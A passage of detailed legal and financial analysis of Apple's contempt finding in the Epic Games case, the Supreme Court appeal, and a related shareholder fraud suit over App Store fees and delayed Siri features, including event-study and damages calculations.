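| Developer keeps from ten customers if one abandons the link | $70.00 | $61.20 | $85.50 |

The last row accounts for what Apple called "breakage", the loss of customers who give up after leaving the app. With no fee, the developer in this example would gain from the link if fewer than about 26% of customers gave up. With the 27% fee, the developer would lose money even if no customers gave up, and would have no savings to pass on as a lower price.

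Apple had reason to know this. In May 2023, the dating app company Bumble told Apple that developers' processing costs significantly exceeded a 3% discount. Apple's own estimates from February 2023 supported the same conclusion.

Matthew Fischer, who ran the App Store, responded in his May 2024 testimony that many purchases would fall outside the seven-day window, bringing the average fee down to around 18%. At that rate the developer in the example would pay 23% in total and be better off. The average would fall that far only if a third of the spending came after the window closed, which seems more plausible for an app with returning customers than for one that sells single items. Judge Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Apple had relied on this reasoning when it chose the fee. By the May 2024 hearing, Apple had no evidence that any large developer would accept its terms.

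### What Apple's managers said under oath

Epic asked the judge on 13 March 2024 to hold Apple in contempt for disobeying a court order. She heard witnesses for six days that May. Alex Roman, a vice president of finance, testified that Apple had chosen the 27% fee on 16 January 2024. Other Apple witnesses said that Apple had based the fee on a study by the consulting firm Analysis Group.

The judge suspected that Apple had constructed this explanation for the hearing, so she ordered the company to hand over every document about the decision. Apple claimed legal privilege over more than a third of the relevant documents, then withdrew about 42% of those claims after a magistrate judge reviewed a sample and found most of the claims in it unjustified.

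The hearing resumed from 24 to 26 February 2025. Carson Oliver, a senior director for the App Store, discussed two proposals that Apple had considered in May 2023. Under the first, Apple would charge no fee but would tightly restrict the links. Under the second, it would charge a 27% fee and lift most of the restrictions. Apple estimated that the first could reduce its revenue by hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, and the second by tens of millions. It eventually combined the 27% fee with the tight restrictions. Oliver accepted that free links would put competitive pressure on Apple's payment system, and that this was one of the injunction's goals.

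Kunnal Vij, a senior finance manager, was asked whether a linked purchase with a 27% fee would cost every developer more than a purchase through Apple's system. He agreed that it would for that particular transaction.

Phil Schiller, a senior executive who attended the whole 2021 trial, testified that he had questioned whether the injunction allowed a fee. In a June 2023 email he wrote that he was "not on team commission/fee". He said he, Cook and Maestri made the final decision at a meeting on 5 July 2023. Maestri favored the fee, so the judge described Cook as the tie-breaker. Marni Goldberg, a communications director, wrote in her notes that a rate of 20% to 23% was under discussion that June but that Maestri "wanted to make it 27 percent".

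This testimony conflicted with what Apple's witnesses had said nine months earlier. Apple had chosen the fee six months before the date Roman gave, and the Analysis Group study was also dated January 2024.

### The contempt order

On 30 April 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers found by clear and convincing evidence that Apple had willfully violated the injunction. She wrote that Apple had chosen the most anticompetitive option every time, and that Cook had ignored Schiller's advice and "chose poorly". She found that Roman had lied under oath and that Apple had adopted his lies by failing to correct them.

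She then barred Apple from charging any fee on purchases outside apps and from imposing most of its other conditions. She also asked federal prosecutors to investigate whether criminal contempt proceedings were appropriate.

### What the Ninth Circuit upheld and reversed

The Ninth Circuit ruled on Apple's appeal on 11 December 2025. It upheld the contempt finding in full and the finding that Apple had acted in bad faith, but reversed part of the remedy.

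| Apple's measure | Ninth Circuit's view of the measure | Result for the judge's ban |
|---|---|---|
| 27% fee | Violated the injunction because it made links unworkable for developers | Total ban on fees reversed; the judge must decide what fee is acceptable |
| No visible buttons | Violated the text | Upheld, with limits |
| Five templates for wording | Violated the text | Upheld, with limits |
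| No links on purchase pages | Violated at least the spirit | Upheld, with limits |
| Warning screen | Violated at least the spirit | Upheld; Apple may show a neutral message |
| No automatic login or product details | Violated at least the spirit | Upheld |
| Exclusion of video and news partners | No finding of a violation | Reversed for now; the judge may reconsider |

Under the limits, Apple can stop developers from making their links more prominent than its own payment option, and it can enforce its general rules on offensive content.

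The court reversed the ban on fees because a civil contempt penalty must compensate the other side or push the offender to obey. A permanent ban did neither, since Apple could not end it by proposing a reasonable fee. The court suggested that Apple could charge for the necessary costs of coordinating links and receive some payment for the intellectual property directly involved. Apple should charge nothing until the judge approves a fee.

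Both sides can therefore cite parts of the ruling. In its petition, Apple describes the case as contempt "for charging a commission" and stresses that the court conceded the injunction's text does not address commissions. But the Ninth Circuit held Apple in contempt for a *prohibitive* commission, and said that some lower fee would be lawful. The reversal did not clear Apple of violating the injunction.

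The ruling is less clear about whether the fee violated the injunction's wording or only its spirit. The court noted that "prohibit" can mean "severely hinder", and reasoned that a large enough fee would stop any rational developer from using links. It compared Apple to the state of Maryland, whose attempt to tax a national bank led to McCulloch v. Maryland (1819). But in a footnote, the court said the ban on prohibitive fees came from the injunction's spirit. The Supreme Court case is largely about the distinction between wording and spirit.

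### Whether Apple misled its investors

As Stempel reported, Apple argues that it never assured investors that its compliance procedures would be foolproof. Whether that is a good answer depends on what "implemented a plan to comply" would have meant to a reasonable investor:

- It could mean only that Apple had adopted a plan and called it a compliance plan. That was true.
- It could mean that the plan satisfied the injunction. This is a legal opinion, and under *Omnicare* Apple would not be liable merely because a judge later disagreed.
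- It could mean that Apple was trying to obey. That is a claim about its purpose, and it was false if Apple had built the plan to keep developers from using links.

Apple's argument works well against the second reading, since a company can try to follow an order and fail, but it does not rebut the third. The National Pension Service alleges something worse than an imperfect procedure, and the judicial findings of bad faith fit that allegation closely. If Apple's leaders chose the fee because it would make links unworkable, the statement was misleading and they knew it. The plaintiff can therefore use the same findings to argue both falsity and scienter.

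The findings leave the matter open, partly because Apple published the terms of its plan. From 16 January 2024, anyone could read about the 27% fee and compare it with the cost of processing a card payment. Epic's contempt motion was also public seven weeks before the class period began, and Microsoft, Meta, Spotify and other companies had filed briefs in support. Investors knew that Apple's compliance was in dispute but not about the revenue estimates, Schiller's objections or the reasons for the fee, so the plaintiff's case depends on what Apple concealed about its purpose.

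Materiality is also open to argument. A loss of $1 billion would be about a quarter of one percent of Apple's annual sales. Fees bring in money at little extra cost, so the loss would be a larger share of operating income, but probably still below one percent. The plaintiff can reply that investors also care whether a company's leaders are defying a federal judge.

#### Intent toward a court and intent toward investors

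Judge Gonzalez Rogers decided whether Apple had meant to evade her order, not whether it had meant to deceive shareholders. The two questions are closely related here, because someone who knows that a plan is meant to defeat an order also knows that calling it a plan to comply is misleading. But an executive might have imposed the harshest terms on developers that he thought the injunction allowed, without believing that he had told investors anything false.

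Some of Apple's internal notes support that possibility. One from September 2021 reads "Commission is ok under YGR" (the judge's initials), although the same notes include the question of whether charging one was "fine to do". Notes from June 2023 describe a plan to devise several models within "what we think the judge will accept" and to begin with the minimum. Apple's staff evidently thought about the legal limits, but the notes can also support the plaintiff, since people who expect to start with the minimum and negotiate upward may suspect that the minimum is not enough.

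The evidence differs for each executive:

- Cook attended two of the June 2023 meetings, helped make the final decision and signed the annual report for fiscal 2024. The inference that he knew the plan's purpose is strong.
- Maestri argued for the 27% fee and signed reports that described the plan. According to the judge, however, he had neither attended the whole trial nor read her 180-page decision. He might therefore say that he did not understand what the injunction required. A court could equally find it reckless to vouch for compliance with an order on that basis.
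- Parekh did not become chief financial officer until January 2025. The judge's account of the 2023 meetings does not name him, and he signed his first quarterly report before the February testimony. The case against him is much weaker.

Maestri's pay also matters more here than in the Siri claim. Apple beat his top sales target by only about $1 billion in fiscal 2024, and allowing links without a fee might have cost Apple that much or more, so the fee may have helped it reach the target. But that gave Apple a motive mainly for charging the fee, and only indirectly for misdescribing it to investors.

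The documents and testimony are probably enough for the claim against Apple and Cook to survive a motion to dismiss on falsity and scienter. Judge Wise does not have to adopt another judge's conclusions, but the plaintiff can allege the underlying facts. The complaint would still have to connect the deception to the investors' losses.

### The question before the Supreme Court

Apple asked the Supreme Court for review on 21 May 2026. Its petition raised two questions, and on 30 June the Court accepted only the first. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), the official notice of the question, sets out two alternatives:

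- A court may hold a party in civil contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the injunction is silent about the conduct.
- A court must find a violation of an order that "clearly and unambiguously proscribes the precise conduct at issue".

The Supreme Court agreed to consider the test for contempt but declined to consider whether the injunction should protect all developers or only Epic. It could announce a test and leave the Ninth Circuit to apply it. This is narrower than the review described in Constantin (2026), *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*, which said the justices would review whether Apple had violated the order with its 27% fee.

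#### The arguments about contempt

Apple argues that the injunction did not give it fair warning. A judge who finds contempt punishes disobedience of her own order, often without a jury, so the order's wording should make clear to the person bound by it what it forbids. Federal procedure requires injunctions to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court spoke of "explicit notice" of the conduct that an order outlaws. Apple also says that Epic could have asked the judge to amend the injunction to cover fees.

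Apple relies on decisions from four other federal appeals courts. In one, *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2013), a judge had blocked the Interior Department from enforcing a ban on offshore drilling. The department soon issued a new ban with the same scope. The Fifth Circuit reversed a contempt finding because the new ban did not violate the injunction as the judge had written it, regardless of what the department had intended.

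The opposing argument is that no judge can foresee every way around an order. The Ninth Circuit drew on *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper* (1949), in which the Supreme Court refused to excuse a company merely because the injunction did not name its scheme. Otherwise, a defendant could invent a new scheme each time the injunction was amended and never face a penalty. Apple replies that the company in *McComb* had broken the injunction's express terms, which covered any violation of a particular statute.

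Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Supreme Court Will Consider Challenge to Contempt Order* reports that Epic denied that the appeals courts disagree. In its reply, Apple (2026) insisted that the Ninth Circuit based its decision on the "spirit" rule. This matters to Apple because a court applying a stricter test could uphold the finding about the fee if it accepted that a prohibitive fee "prohibits" links in the ordinary sense of the word.

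In *Taggart*, the Court adopted a mostly objective test, under which contempt is inappropriate if there is a fair ground of doubt about whether the order barred the conduct. It added that a party's bad faith may justify civil contempt sanctions. The first principle helps Apple, which argues that the order's text does not address the conduct, and the second helps the other side because of the findings about Apple's motives.

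#### The briefs and the argument date

Apple filed its main brief on 14 September 2026. Law360's *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order* reported that Apple argued it should not be punished for violating an injunction's spirit. The U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), lists briefs filed the following week by outside groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations. The federal government filed a brief supporting neither party and later asked to take part in the oral argument.

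Epic filed its brief on 13 November. *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026) reports that a Utah-led coalition of 32 states and the District of Columbia then urged the Court to uphold the contempt ruling, as did Spotify and Microsoft. The dating company Match Group joined the Spotify and Microsoft brief. A group of former federal judges and the American Antitrust Institute also filed briefs later that week.

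The justices will hear the argument on 11 January 2027. The parties had asked for 30 more days to write their main briefs, and according to their letter, *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc., No. 25-1311* (2026), briefing would be complete by 14 December.

### The pause in the shareholder case

Judge Wise paused the shareholder case on 17 July 2026, 17 days after the Supreme Court agreed to hear Apple's appeal. According to Kessler Topaz, she paused it because the Supreme Court's ruling could affect the case. She also scheduled a status conference, a short hearing about how the case should proceed, for 2 February 2027.

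That is only three weeks after the oral argument. The Supreme Court usually takes months to decide an argued case and normally finishes the term's decisions by early July. Judge Wise will therefore probably hold the conference before the ruling, and the pause could last until the summer of 2027.

The Epic case has continued. Apple cited the shareholder pause when it tried to halt the case, as 9to5Mac reported, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused. According to the U.S. Supreme Court docket, Justice Elena Kagan stopped the case for about a day in August while she considered Apple's request, then denied the request. Law360's *Apple Gets Brief Pause In App Store Case From High Court* covered the temporary order.

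Judge Gonzalez Rogers has to decide what Apple may charge developers now, and Apple cannot collect a fee on linked purchases until she does. *Epic Games presses Apple on 'linked-out' fees* (Wilts, 2026) reported that Apple had proposed rates from 5% to 15%. Even at 15%, a developer with 5% processing costs would pay 20% in total, below the standard 30%. Judge Wise, by contrast, has to assess past statements about compliance, and might have to redo much of her analysis if the law of contempt changed.

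### What each outcome would do to the App Store claim

If Epic wins, the National Pension Service keeps the findings it relies on most. Apple would find it much harder to argue that the plan complied, or that its leaders reasonably thought it did. The plaintiff would still have to show materiality and loss causation.

A final ruling for Epic could also help the shareholders after the motion to dismiss is decided. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company sued by its shareholders could not dispute a finding from an earlier government lawsuit that its statement to them was misleading. Judge Wise might similarly stop Apple from disputing that it violated the injunction in bad faith, if those findings were necessary to the contempt judgment. She could not normally apply the rule to Cook, Maestri or Parekh, because they were not parties to the Epic case. The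 rule also would not cover whether Apple intended to deceive investors, which Judge Gonzalez Rogers did not decide.

A win for Apple would weaken the claim but might not end it. If the Supreme Court holds that only clear text can support contempt, and that the injunction did not clearly forbid the fee, Apple could argue that its executives reasonably believed in 2024 that the plan was lawful. That would support an honest explanation for the statement to investors, and Judge Wise must weigh such explanations under *Tellabs*.

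A ruling that Apple did not commit contempt would leave open whether it complied with the order. Courts require an order to be clear before they punish someone for violating it, because punishment without warning is unfair. A company can therefore avoid a penalty even if it violated the best reading of the order.

The Ninth Circuit also found that two of Apple's restrictions, the invisible buttons and the fixed templates, violated the injunction's text. The accepted question concerns conduct that an injunction does not address, so those findings could stand even if Apple wins on the fee. The National Pension Service could then argue that Apple's plan failed to comply for reasons that did not depend on the injunction's spirit. But the claim would be narrower, and would lose much of its financial importance if the restrictions mattered less to Apple's revenue than the fee.

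A new test for contempt also would not change the internal documents, which show what Cook and Maestri had read and what Schiller had told colleagues. Apple argues in its petition that the findings of bad faith were tied to the belief that it had violated the injunction's spirit. If that belief was legally wrong, Apple can fairly ask Judge Wise to disregard the label "bad faith", but it will find it harder to explain away evidence that its staff expected the fee to keep developers from using links.

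The Court could also send the case back to the Ninth Circuit to apply a new test. Judge Wise would then have the Supreme Court ruling she was waiting for, but not a final answer on whether Apple was in contempt. She would have to either extend the pause or decide the motion on the evidence already in the complaint.

### Why the Siri claim does not depend on the answer

None of these outcomes affects whether Apple had a working Siri prototype in June 2024, or what Cook knew about the test results in January 2025. The Siri statements did not concern the injunction, and Federighi and Peterson played no part in the reported decisions about App Store fees.

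The National Pension Service might try to connect the claims by arguing that executives who misled a court would also mislead investors about Siri. Judge Wise could weigh the contempt findings along with the other allegations about scienter, but the findings would add little, because Cook's choice of a fee in July 2023 is poor evidence of what an engineer told him about software 18 months later.

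Judge Wise could have ruled on the Siri claim and left the App Store claim for later. A single ruling is practical because the two claims share a complaint, a class period and several defendants, and separate decisions could lead to two rounds of amended complaints. But the delay does more harm to the Siri claim, which depends far more on discovery. If the pause lasts until the summer of 2027, the plaintiff's lawyers will still be waiting for Apple's test reports and film footage three years after Peterson's demonstration.

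## Whether the alleged deception caused the share price falls

Even if Apple's executives knowingly deceived investors, the National Pension Service must also show that the deception cost those investors money. In the filing that Stempel reports, Apple says its share price had ups and downs in 2025 "like many major companies", and that the plaintiff makes "a massive and unsupported leap" in blaming fraud for "temporary price drops". Apple's argument that other events caused the falls would defeat loss causation, while its argument that the price recovered matters mainly to the amount of damages.

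### What loss causation requires

The leading case, *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), also involved a product that did not arrive when expected. Dura had told investors that it expected regulators to approve a new asthma device. When they refused, its share price fell, then recovered almost completely within a week. The Ninth Circuit allowed the investors' claim because the investors said they had paid an inflated price. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, reasoning that a buyer who pays too much but sells before the truth comes out gets the inflated price back. The Court added that if the price is lower by the time of the sale, the cause may be the economy, the industry or unrelated company news.

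The Ninth Circuit now applies an ordinary test of proximate cause, asking whether the misstatement, rather than some other fact, foreseeably caused the loss. In *Mineworkers' Pension Scheme v. First Solar* (2018), investors alleged that First Solar had concealed defects in its solar panels. The court held that they could recover for a fall in the share price that followed poor financial results, even if the market never learned of the fraud, as long as the concealed defects had caused those results.

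The *First Solar* test helps the National Pension Service with Apple's announcement of 7 March 2025, in which Apple said that the new Siri was late but did not say that it had misled anyone. The plaintiff can argue that Apple had concealed the poor state of the software and that the delay was the foreseeable result. But the price would have fallen just as far if Apple had made an honest mistake about its schedule, so the fall is not evidence of intent.

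Causation becomes harder to show if Judge Wise dismisses only some of the claims about Siri. For example, she might find that the safe harbor protects statements about the release schedule but let the claim about the filmed airport demonstration proceed. The price fell when Apple announced a delay, not when anyone revealed that the demonstration was a mock-up. The plaintiff would then have to show that investors had relied on the film as evidence of progress, and that the lack of progress caused the delay. That is plausible, but it requires more causal steps than a claim that Apple broke a promise about dates.

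In *Oregon Public Employees Retirement Fund v. Apollo Group* (2014), the Ninth Circuit required plaintiffs to plead loss causation with the same particularity as the fraud. They must allege facts that plausibly connect the misstatement to a particular fall in the share price, but at this stage they do not need to supply a statistical study or rule out every other cause.

### Reliance on the market price

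Under *Basic*, a court presumes that investors relied on Apple's statements through the market price only if the statements were public and material, the shares traded in an efficient market, and the investors bought after the misstatement and before the truth came out.

Apple's shares almost certainly meet the efficiency requirement. Kessler Topaz points out that they trade on Nasdaq, many analysts follow the company and Apple regularly publishes information. At the class certification stage, Apple could still try to rebut the presumption by showing that its statements did not affect the price, as the Supreme Court allowed in *Halliburton v. Erica P. John Fund* (2014).

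The Siri statements of June 2024 may have pushed up Apple's share price, which rose about 7% on 11 June, the day after the WWDC keynote. But Apple presented many features in the keynote and later delivered most of them, so only part of the rise can be due to Siri. The statements about the injunction probably caused no comparable rise, so the plaintiff would rely on the complaint's alternative theory for them, that false reassurance kept the price from falling.

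Kessler Topaz also invokes *Affiliated Ute Citizens v. United States* (1972), which lets courts presume reliance when a defendant has failed to disclose something important. The Ninth Circuit limits that presumption to cases mainly about omissions. In 2021 it refused to apply the presumption in a case about Volkswagen's diesel emissions, because the investors there also relied on many affirmative statements. The complaint against Apple probably has the same problem, since it lists statements under fifteen dated headings, but the plaintiff doesn't need this second presumption if *Basic* applies.

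In an efficient market, the share price quickly absorbs all public information, so repeating old news should not move it. The plaintiff therefore has to identify something new in each event that it blames for a fall.

### The five alleged disclosures

The complaint identifies five occasions on which the truth allegedly emerged, or a concealed risk came to pass:

| Disclosure in 2025 | What became public | Claim | Closing prices | Fall |
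|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24–26 February | Testimony in the Epic case that Apple had seen a compliance risk in its fee and had modeled the lost revenue | App Store | $247.04 on 25 February to $240.36 on 26 February | $6.68 (2.7%) |
| 7 March | Apple's statement that the new Siri would take longer | Siri | $239.07 on 7 March to $227.48 on 10 March | $11.59 (4.8%) |
| 12 March | A Morgan Stanley report that the delay would reduce iPhone upgrades | Siri | $220.84 on 11 March to $209.68 on 13 March | $11.16 (5.1%) |
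| 3 April | A Wall Street Journal column accusing Apple of overpromising | Siri | $223.89 on 2 April to $203.19 on 3 April | $20.70 (9.2%) |
| 30 April–1 May | The contempt order, then Cook's remarks on legal risk and Siri | Both | $212.50 on 30 April to $198.89 on 5 May | $13.61 (6.4%) |

The earlier Coral Springs complaint cited a sixth share price fall. According to BLB&G, Apple's shares fell $2.47, or 1.2%, when the company said little about Siri at WWDC on 9 June 2025. The National Pension Service no longer relies on that fall.

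Kessler Topaz writes that the timing and size of the declines "negate any inference" that wider market conditions caused them. The price data contradict this for at least one date, 3 April, and weaken it for others.

### How an event study separates the causes

Economists use an event study to estimate how much of a share's movement on a given day was unusual. They first compare the share's past daily returns with those of a market index, often over about a year, to find the normal relationship between them. They then subtract the return that this relationship predicts from the actual return:

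abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is Apple's return on the day and M is the index's return on the same day. β (beta) is the percentage by which Apple's share price usually moves when the index moves by 1%, and α (alpha) is Apple's average return on a day when the index does not move.

On Monday 10 March 2025, the first trading day after Apple announced the Siri delay, Apple fell 4.85%. According to the Associated Press in *Stock Sell-Off Worsened Monday* (2025), the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 155.64 points to 5,614.56, a loss of 2.70%. The Nasdaq Composite, which contains more technology companies, fell 4.00%. The result depends heavily on the index and the beta. With alpha set to zero for simplicity, three reasonable choices give:

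| | S&P 500, β = 1 | S&P 500, β = 1.2 | Nasdaq, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted return for Apple | −2.70% | −3.24% | −4.00% |
| Actual return | −4.85% | −4.85% | −4.85% |
| Abnormal return | −2.15% | −1.61% | −0.85% |
| Abnormal fall per share | $5.14 | $3.85 | $2.03 |

The delay may account for less than half of the $11.59 fall, and perhaps less than a fifth. The Nasdaq comparison probably understates the delay's effect, because Apple is one of the largest companies in that index and its fall pulled the index down. An expert would normally remove Apple from the index or build one from similar companies.

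The economist then checks whether the abnormal return is too large to be ordinary noise. Suppose Apple's returns normally differ from the prediction with a standard deviation of one percentage point. To pass the test at the usual 95% standard, the abnormal return then has to be at least 1.96 points from zero. Only the first of the three results passes. This method would often fail to detect a true effect of 1%, so a result that fails the test would not prove that the delay had no effect.

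That day's news supports both sides. Investors were selling technology shares over fears about President Trump's tariffs. Nvidia, which had no assistant like Siri, fell 5.1%, slightly more than Apple. AP quoted Chris Larkin of E-Trade as saying that almost every other force in the market was "taking a back seat to tariffs". But Citigroup cut its forecast for 2025 iPhone sales growth from 5% to 2% the same day, citing the Siri delay.

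Kessler Topaz measures the fall from Friday's closing price but does not give the hour at which Apple announced the delay. If investors learned of it while the market was still open on Friday, an efficient market should have begun to react that afternoon, yet Friday's price of $239.07 was Apple's highest close of the month.

The same comparison with the S&P 500 gives a rough check on all five falls:

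| Trading days in 2025 | Apple | S&P 500 | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | −2.7% | 0.0% | Not clear |
| 10 March | −4.8% | −2.7% | A wider fall in technology shares |
| 12–13 March | −5.1% | −0.9% | Tariff fears, and the delay was already public |
| 3 April | −9.2% | −4.8% | Tariffs on countries where Apple makes its products |
| 1–5 May | −6.4% | +1.5% | Apple's forecast of higher costs from tariffs |

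Comparing Apple's share price with a market index removes only the effects of events that moved the whole market. It cannot separate the effects of two pieces of Apple news that came out at the same time, and a tariff that harms Apple more than other companies will look like news about Apple alone.

### The Morgan Stanley report

On 12 March, Morgan Stanley cut its target for Apple's share price from $275 to $252. The bank had expected the new Siri in April 2025 and thought it would persuade more people to replace their iPhones that autumn. It lowered its forecast of iPhone shipments for fiscal 2026 because the feature was now unlikely to arrive until after the iPhone 17 launched.

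The bank supported this with a survey in which about half of the iPhone owners who had not upgraded to an iPhone 16 said the delayed rollout of Apple Intelligence had affected their decision. This is the best evidence in the complaint that Apple's AI features influenced demand, and it helps the plaintiff on materiality as well as causation. If customers cared that much about the features, a reasonable investor would probably care about them too.

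But the survey is from 2024, before Apple announced the Siri delay, so the respondents can only have been reacting to the gradual release of Apple Intelligence, which Apple had disclosed. The question, as Kessler Topaz reports it, did not separate Siri from Writing Tools or Genmoji, and an "impact" on a decision can be slight. People also explain their own choices unreliably. Someone who kept an old phone mainly to save money may still agree that the missing features played a part. So the figure does not mean that half of these customers would have bought an iPhone 16 if Siri had been ready.

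The Morgan Stanley report also may not have contained anything new. Investors had known about the delay since 7 March, and Citigroup had already drawn the obvious conclusion about iPhone sales. In *In re BofI Holding Securities Litigation* (2020), the Ninth Circuit accepted that an analysis of public information can reveal something new, but it rejected blog posts by anonymous short sellers, who stood to profit if the share price fell. Morgan Stanley is a far more credible source and had its own survey data, so the plaintiff can reasonably argue that the bank showed investors what the delay would cost.

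The price movements give this argument some support. The S&P 500 rose about 0.5% on 12 March. It fell 1.4% the next day, and the Nasdaq lost 2%, according to AP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 3/13/2025* (2025). Over the two days, Apple fell more than four percentage points further than the S&P 500. Investor's Business Daily wrote at the time that cuts to iPhone forecasts had "weighed on Apple stock". On these figures, the Morgan Stanley report helps the plaintiff more than Apple's own announcement does, although a two-day period leaves more room for other causes than a single day.

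Kessler Topaz does not count 11 March, the day between its first two Siri events. Apple's shares fell another 2.9% that day, while the S&P 500 fell 0.8% and the Nasdaq 0.2%, according to AP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 3/11/2025* (2025). The firm may have left out that fall because it could not point to any new disclosure. The plaintiff could argue that investors took several days to understand the delay, but a slow reaction would be hard to reconcile with its claim that the market for Apple's shares was efficient.

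### The fall of 3 April

The largest of the five falls is the weakest evidence that the alleged deception lowered Apple's share price. After the market closed on 2 April 2025, Trump announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The next day the S&P 500 fell 4.8% and the Nasdaq fell 6%, according to KAAL's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 4/3/2025* (2025). The complaint's account of Apple's fall that day mentions only a newspaper column.

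Apple fell further than either index because its business was especially exposed to the tariffs. Axios' *Trump tariffs shake foundations of Apple's iPhone empire* (2025) noted that Apple had moved some of its manufacturing from China to Vietnam and India, and that the tariffs covered those countries too. Morgan Stanley, which three weeks earlier had blamed Siri for weaker iPhone sales, now talked about costs. Its analyst Erik Woodring called Apple one of the companies worst placed to absorb the tariffs, according to Kiplinger's *Stock Market Today*.

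Other hardware companies did worse. Fortune (2025) reported that Dell fell 19% and HP 16%. The Wall Street Journal column criticized Amazon as well as Apple, and Amazon fell 9%, but so did Meta, which the headline did not name. When Trump paused most of the tariffs on 9 April, Apple gained about 15% in a day.

The column contained little that could have moved the price even on a quiet day. The columnist reviewed the WWDC presentation and the Bella Ramsey advertisement, and wrote that "we have been misled". Both had been public for months, and Apple had announced the delay four weeks earlier. A columnist's opinion that a company overpromised can hurt its reputation, but the complaint does not identify any fact about Siri that investors learned from the column.

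Kessler Topaz seems to know that 3 April is a weak date. The firm's web page on the case, *Apple, Inc.*, describes the other four disclosures and leaves that one out. Judge Wise can take judicial notice of public market prices without treating them as Apple's evidence, and she could well find it implausible that the alleged deception caused that day's fall. Such a finding would remove almost a third of the total fall the complaint relies on, but it would not defeat the Siri claim, which needs only one adequately pleaded loss.

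### The App Store disclosures

The information that became public in February closely matched what Apple had allegedly concealed, namely Schiller's objections to the 27% fee and Apple's estimates of what real compliance would cost.

Bloomberg, TechCrunch and others reported Schiller's testimony on the evening of 24 February, but Apple's shares barely moved the next day, closing at $247.04, down from $247.10. They fell 2.7% on 26 February, after Oliver testified that the fee could save Apple "hundreds of millions if not billions of dollars". The research firm Washington Analysis wrote in a report that day that the testimony showed how much was at stake. The S&P 500 was almost unchanged, so the general market does not explain the fall.

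The size of the fall is also believable, though rather high. A permanent 2.7% loss of operating income would have been about $3.3 billion a year, based on Apple's fiscal 2024 results. One analyst quoted in the complaint later estimated that Apple would lose about 3% of its operating income if a fifth of App Store payments moved to outside providers. But investors learned in February that such a loss was more likely, not that it was certain, so the testimony may explain only part of the fall.

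Washington Analysis estimated a 90% chance that the judge would find a violation and a 65% chance that she would ban fees on linked purchases. If investors agreed, the share price already reflected much of the expected loss two months before the contempt order. For example, if a ban would reduce the value of a share by $10, investors who thought it 65% likely would already have deducted $6.50, and the order would remove only the remaining $3.50.

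Apple's shares rose slightly after the order. Judge Gonzalez Rogers issued it after the market closed on 30 April, when the price was $212.50. The next day Apple closed at $213.32, according to Interactive Brokers. The entire fall that the complaint attributes to "April 30 and May 1" came on the two trading days after that.

When Apple reported its quarterly results on the evening of 1 May, Cook told analysts that tariffs would add an estimated $900 million to costs in the current quarter, that the legal cases carried risk and that the new Siri needed more time. Around midday on 2 May, Apple's shares were down 3.5% while the main indexes were up 1% or more. FXStreet (2025) attributed the disappointment mainly to the tariff costs. The shares fell by more than 3% again on 5 May, as Apple prepared to appeal the contempt order, according to GuruFocus' *Apple (AAPL) Appeals App Store Ruling Amid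 Decline in Major Indices* (2025). Investors could not have learned of an earlier deception from news of an appeal.

Some analysts did connect the fall with the issues the plaintiff raised. On 2 May the investment bank Oppenheimer lowered its forecasts for Apple, citing among other things the possible loss of App Store commissions and "underwhelming Apple Intelligence features". The day before, it had estimated that the App Store ruling could reduce operating profit by a low single-digit percentage. That is probably enough to make some connection plausible at this stage, but a jury would need a way to divide the fall among the ruling, Siri and the tariffs. It would probably attribute only a small share to Cook's remarks about Siri, because Apple had already said in March that it expected the features "in the coming year".

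### How damages per share work

Damages for investors who prove fraud are usually the amount by which the deception inflated the share price when they bought, minus any inflation that remained when they sold. Investors cannot simply recover the whole fall in the price.

The March figures show how this works. Take the simplest comparison with the S&P 500 and suppose, generously, that the abnormal falls were entirely due to Siri. The inflation that came out of the price was then about $5 per share on 10 March and $9 on 12 and 13 March, or $14 in total. If the inflation had been constant since June 2024:

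- An investor who bought in September 2024 and still held the share after 13 March would have a loss of $14.
- One who bought on 11 March, after the first disclosure, would have a loss of $9.
- One who bought in September and sold in January would have no loss, because the sale price was as inflated as the purchase price.

The assumption of constant inflation favors the plaintiff. In March 2025, investors learned for certain that Siri would be late. If Apple had been candid in June 2024, they would have learned only that a delay was more likely than it seemed. If that had raised their estimate of the risk from 20% to 50%, the deception would have inflated the price by 30% of the eventual loss, or about $4 per share instead of $14. Kessler Topaz will eventually need an expert to estimate what the price would have been on each day if Apple had told the truth.

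Reuters' description of shareholders' potential losses as "hundreds of billions" of dollars is not an estimate of damages. The five price falls in the complaint add up to $63.74 per share. Across the roughly 15 billion Apple shares it reports, that makes about $956 billion in lost market value. This total includes the tariff losses of 3 April and losses on shares held since before the class period, whose owners did not buy at an inflated price.

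The complaint asks for an unspecified amount "to be proven at trial". Any award would depend on how many shares class members bought during the class period and kept until a disclosure. If that number were two billion, each dollar of inflation in the share price would add $2 billion to the damages.

### What the later recovery changes

The PSLRA also limits damages, because Congress thought investors often overreact to bad news. An investor who still holds the shares cannot recover more than the purchase price minus the average closing price over the 90 days that begin with the corrective disclosure. For an investor who sells during those 90 days, the average runs only to the date of the sale.

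If the period began on 1 May 2025, it ended on 29 July. Apple's closing prices from May to July ranged from $195.27 to $214.40, according to Convex Trade's *Apple (AAPL) in 2025*, and the average was probably close to $205. With that figure and the assumed inflation of $14, three investors who kept their shares would recover different amounts:

| Purchase price | Limit under the PSLRA | Recovery per share |
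|---|---|---|
| $259.02, the highest close of the class period | $54.02 | $14 |
| $210 | $5 | $5 |
| $195 | $0 | $0 |

Only the App Store claim can help class members who bought in the five weeks before WWDC. Apple's shares traded below $200 throughout those weeks, so under the limit, buyers who still held their shares when the contempt order came out would probably recover nothing, even if they proved every part of the claim.

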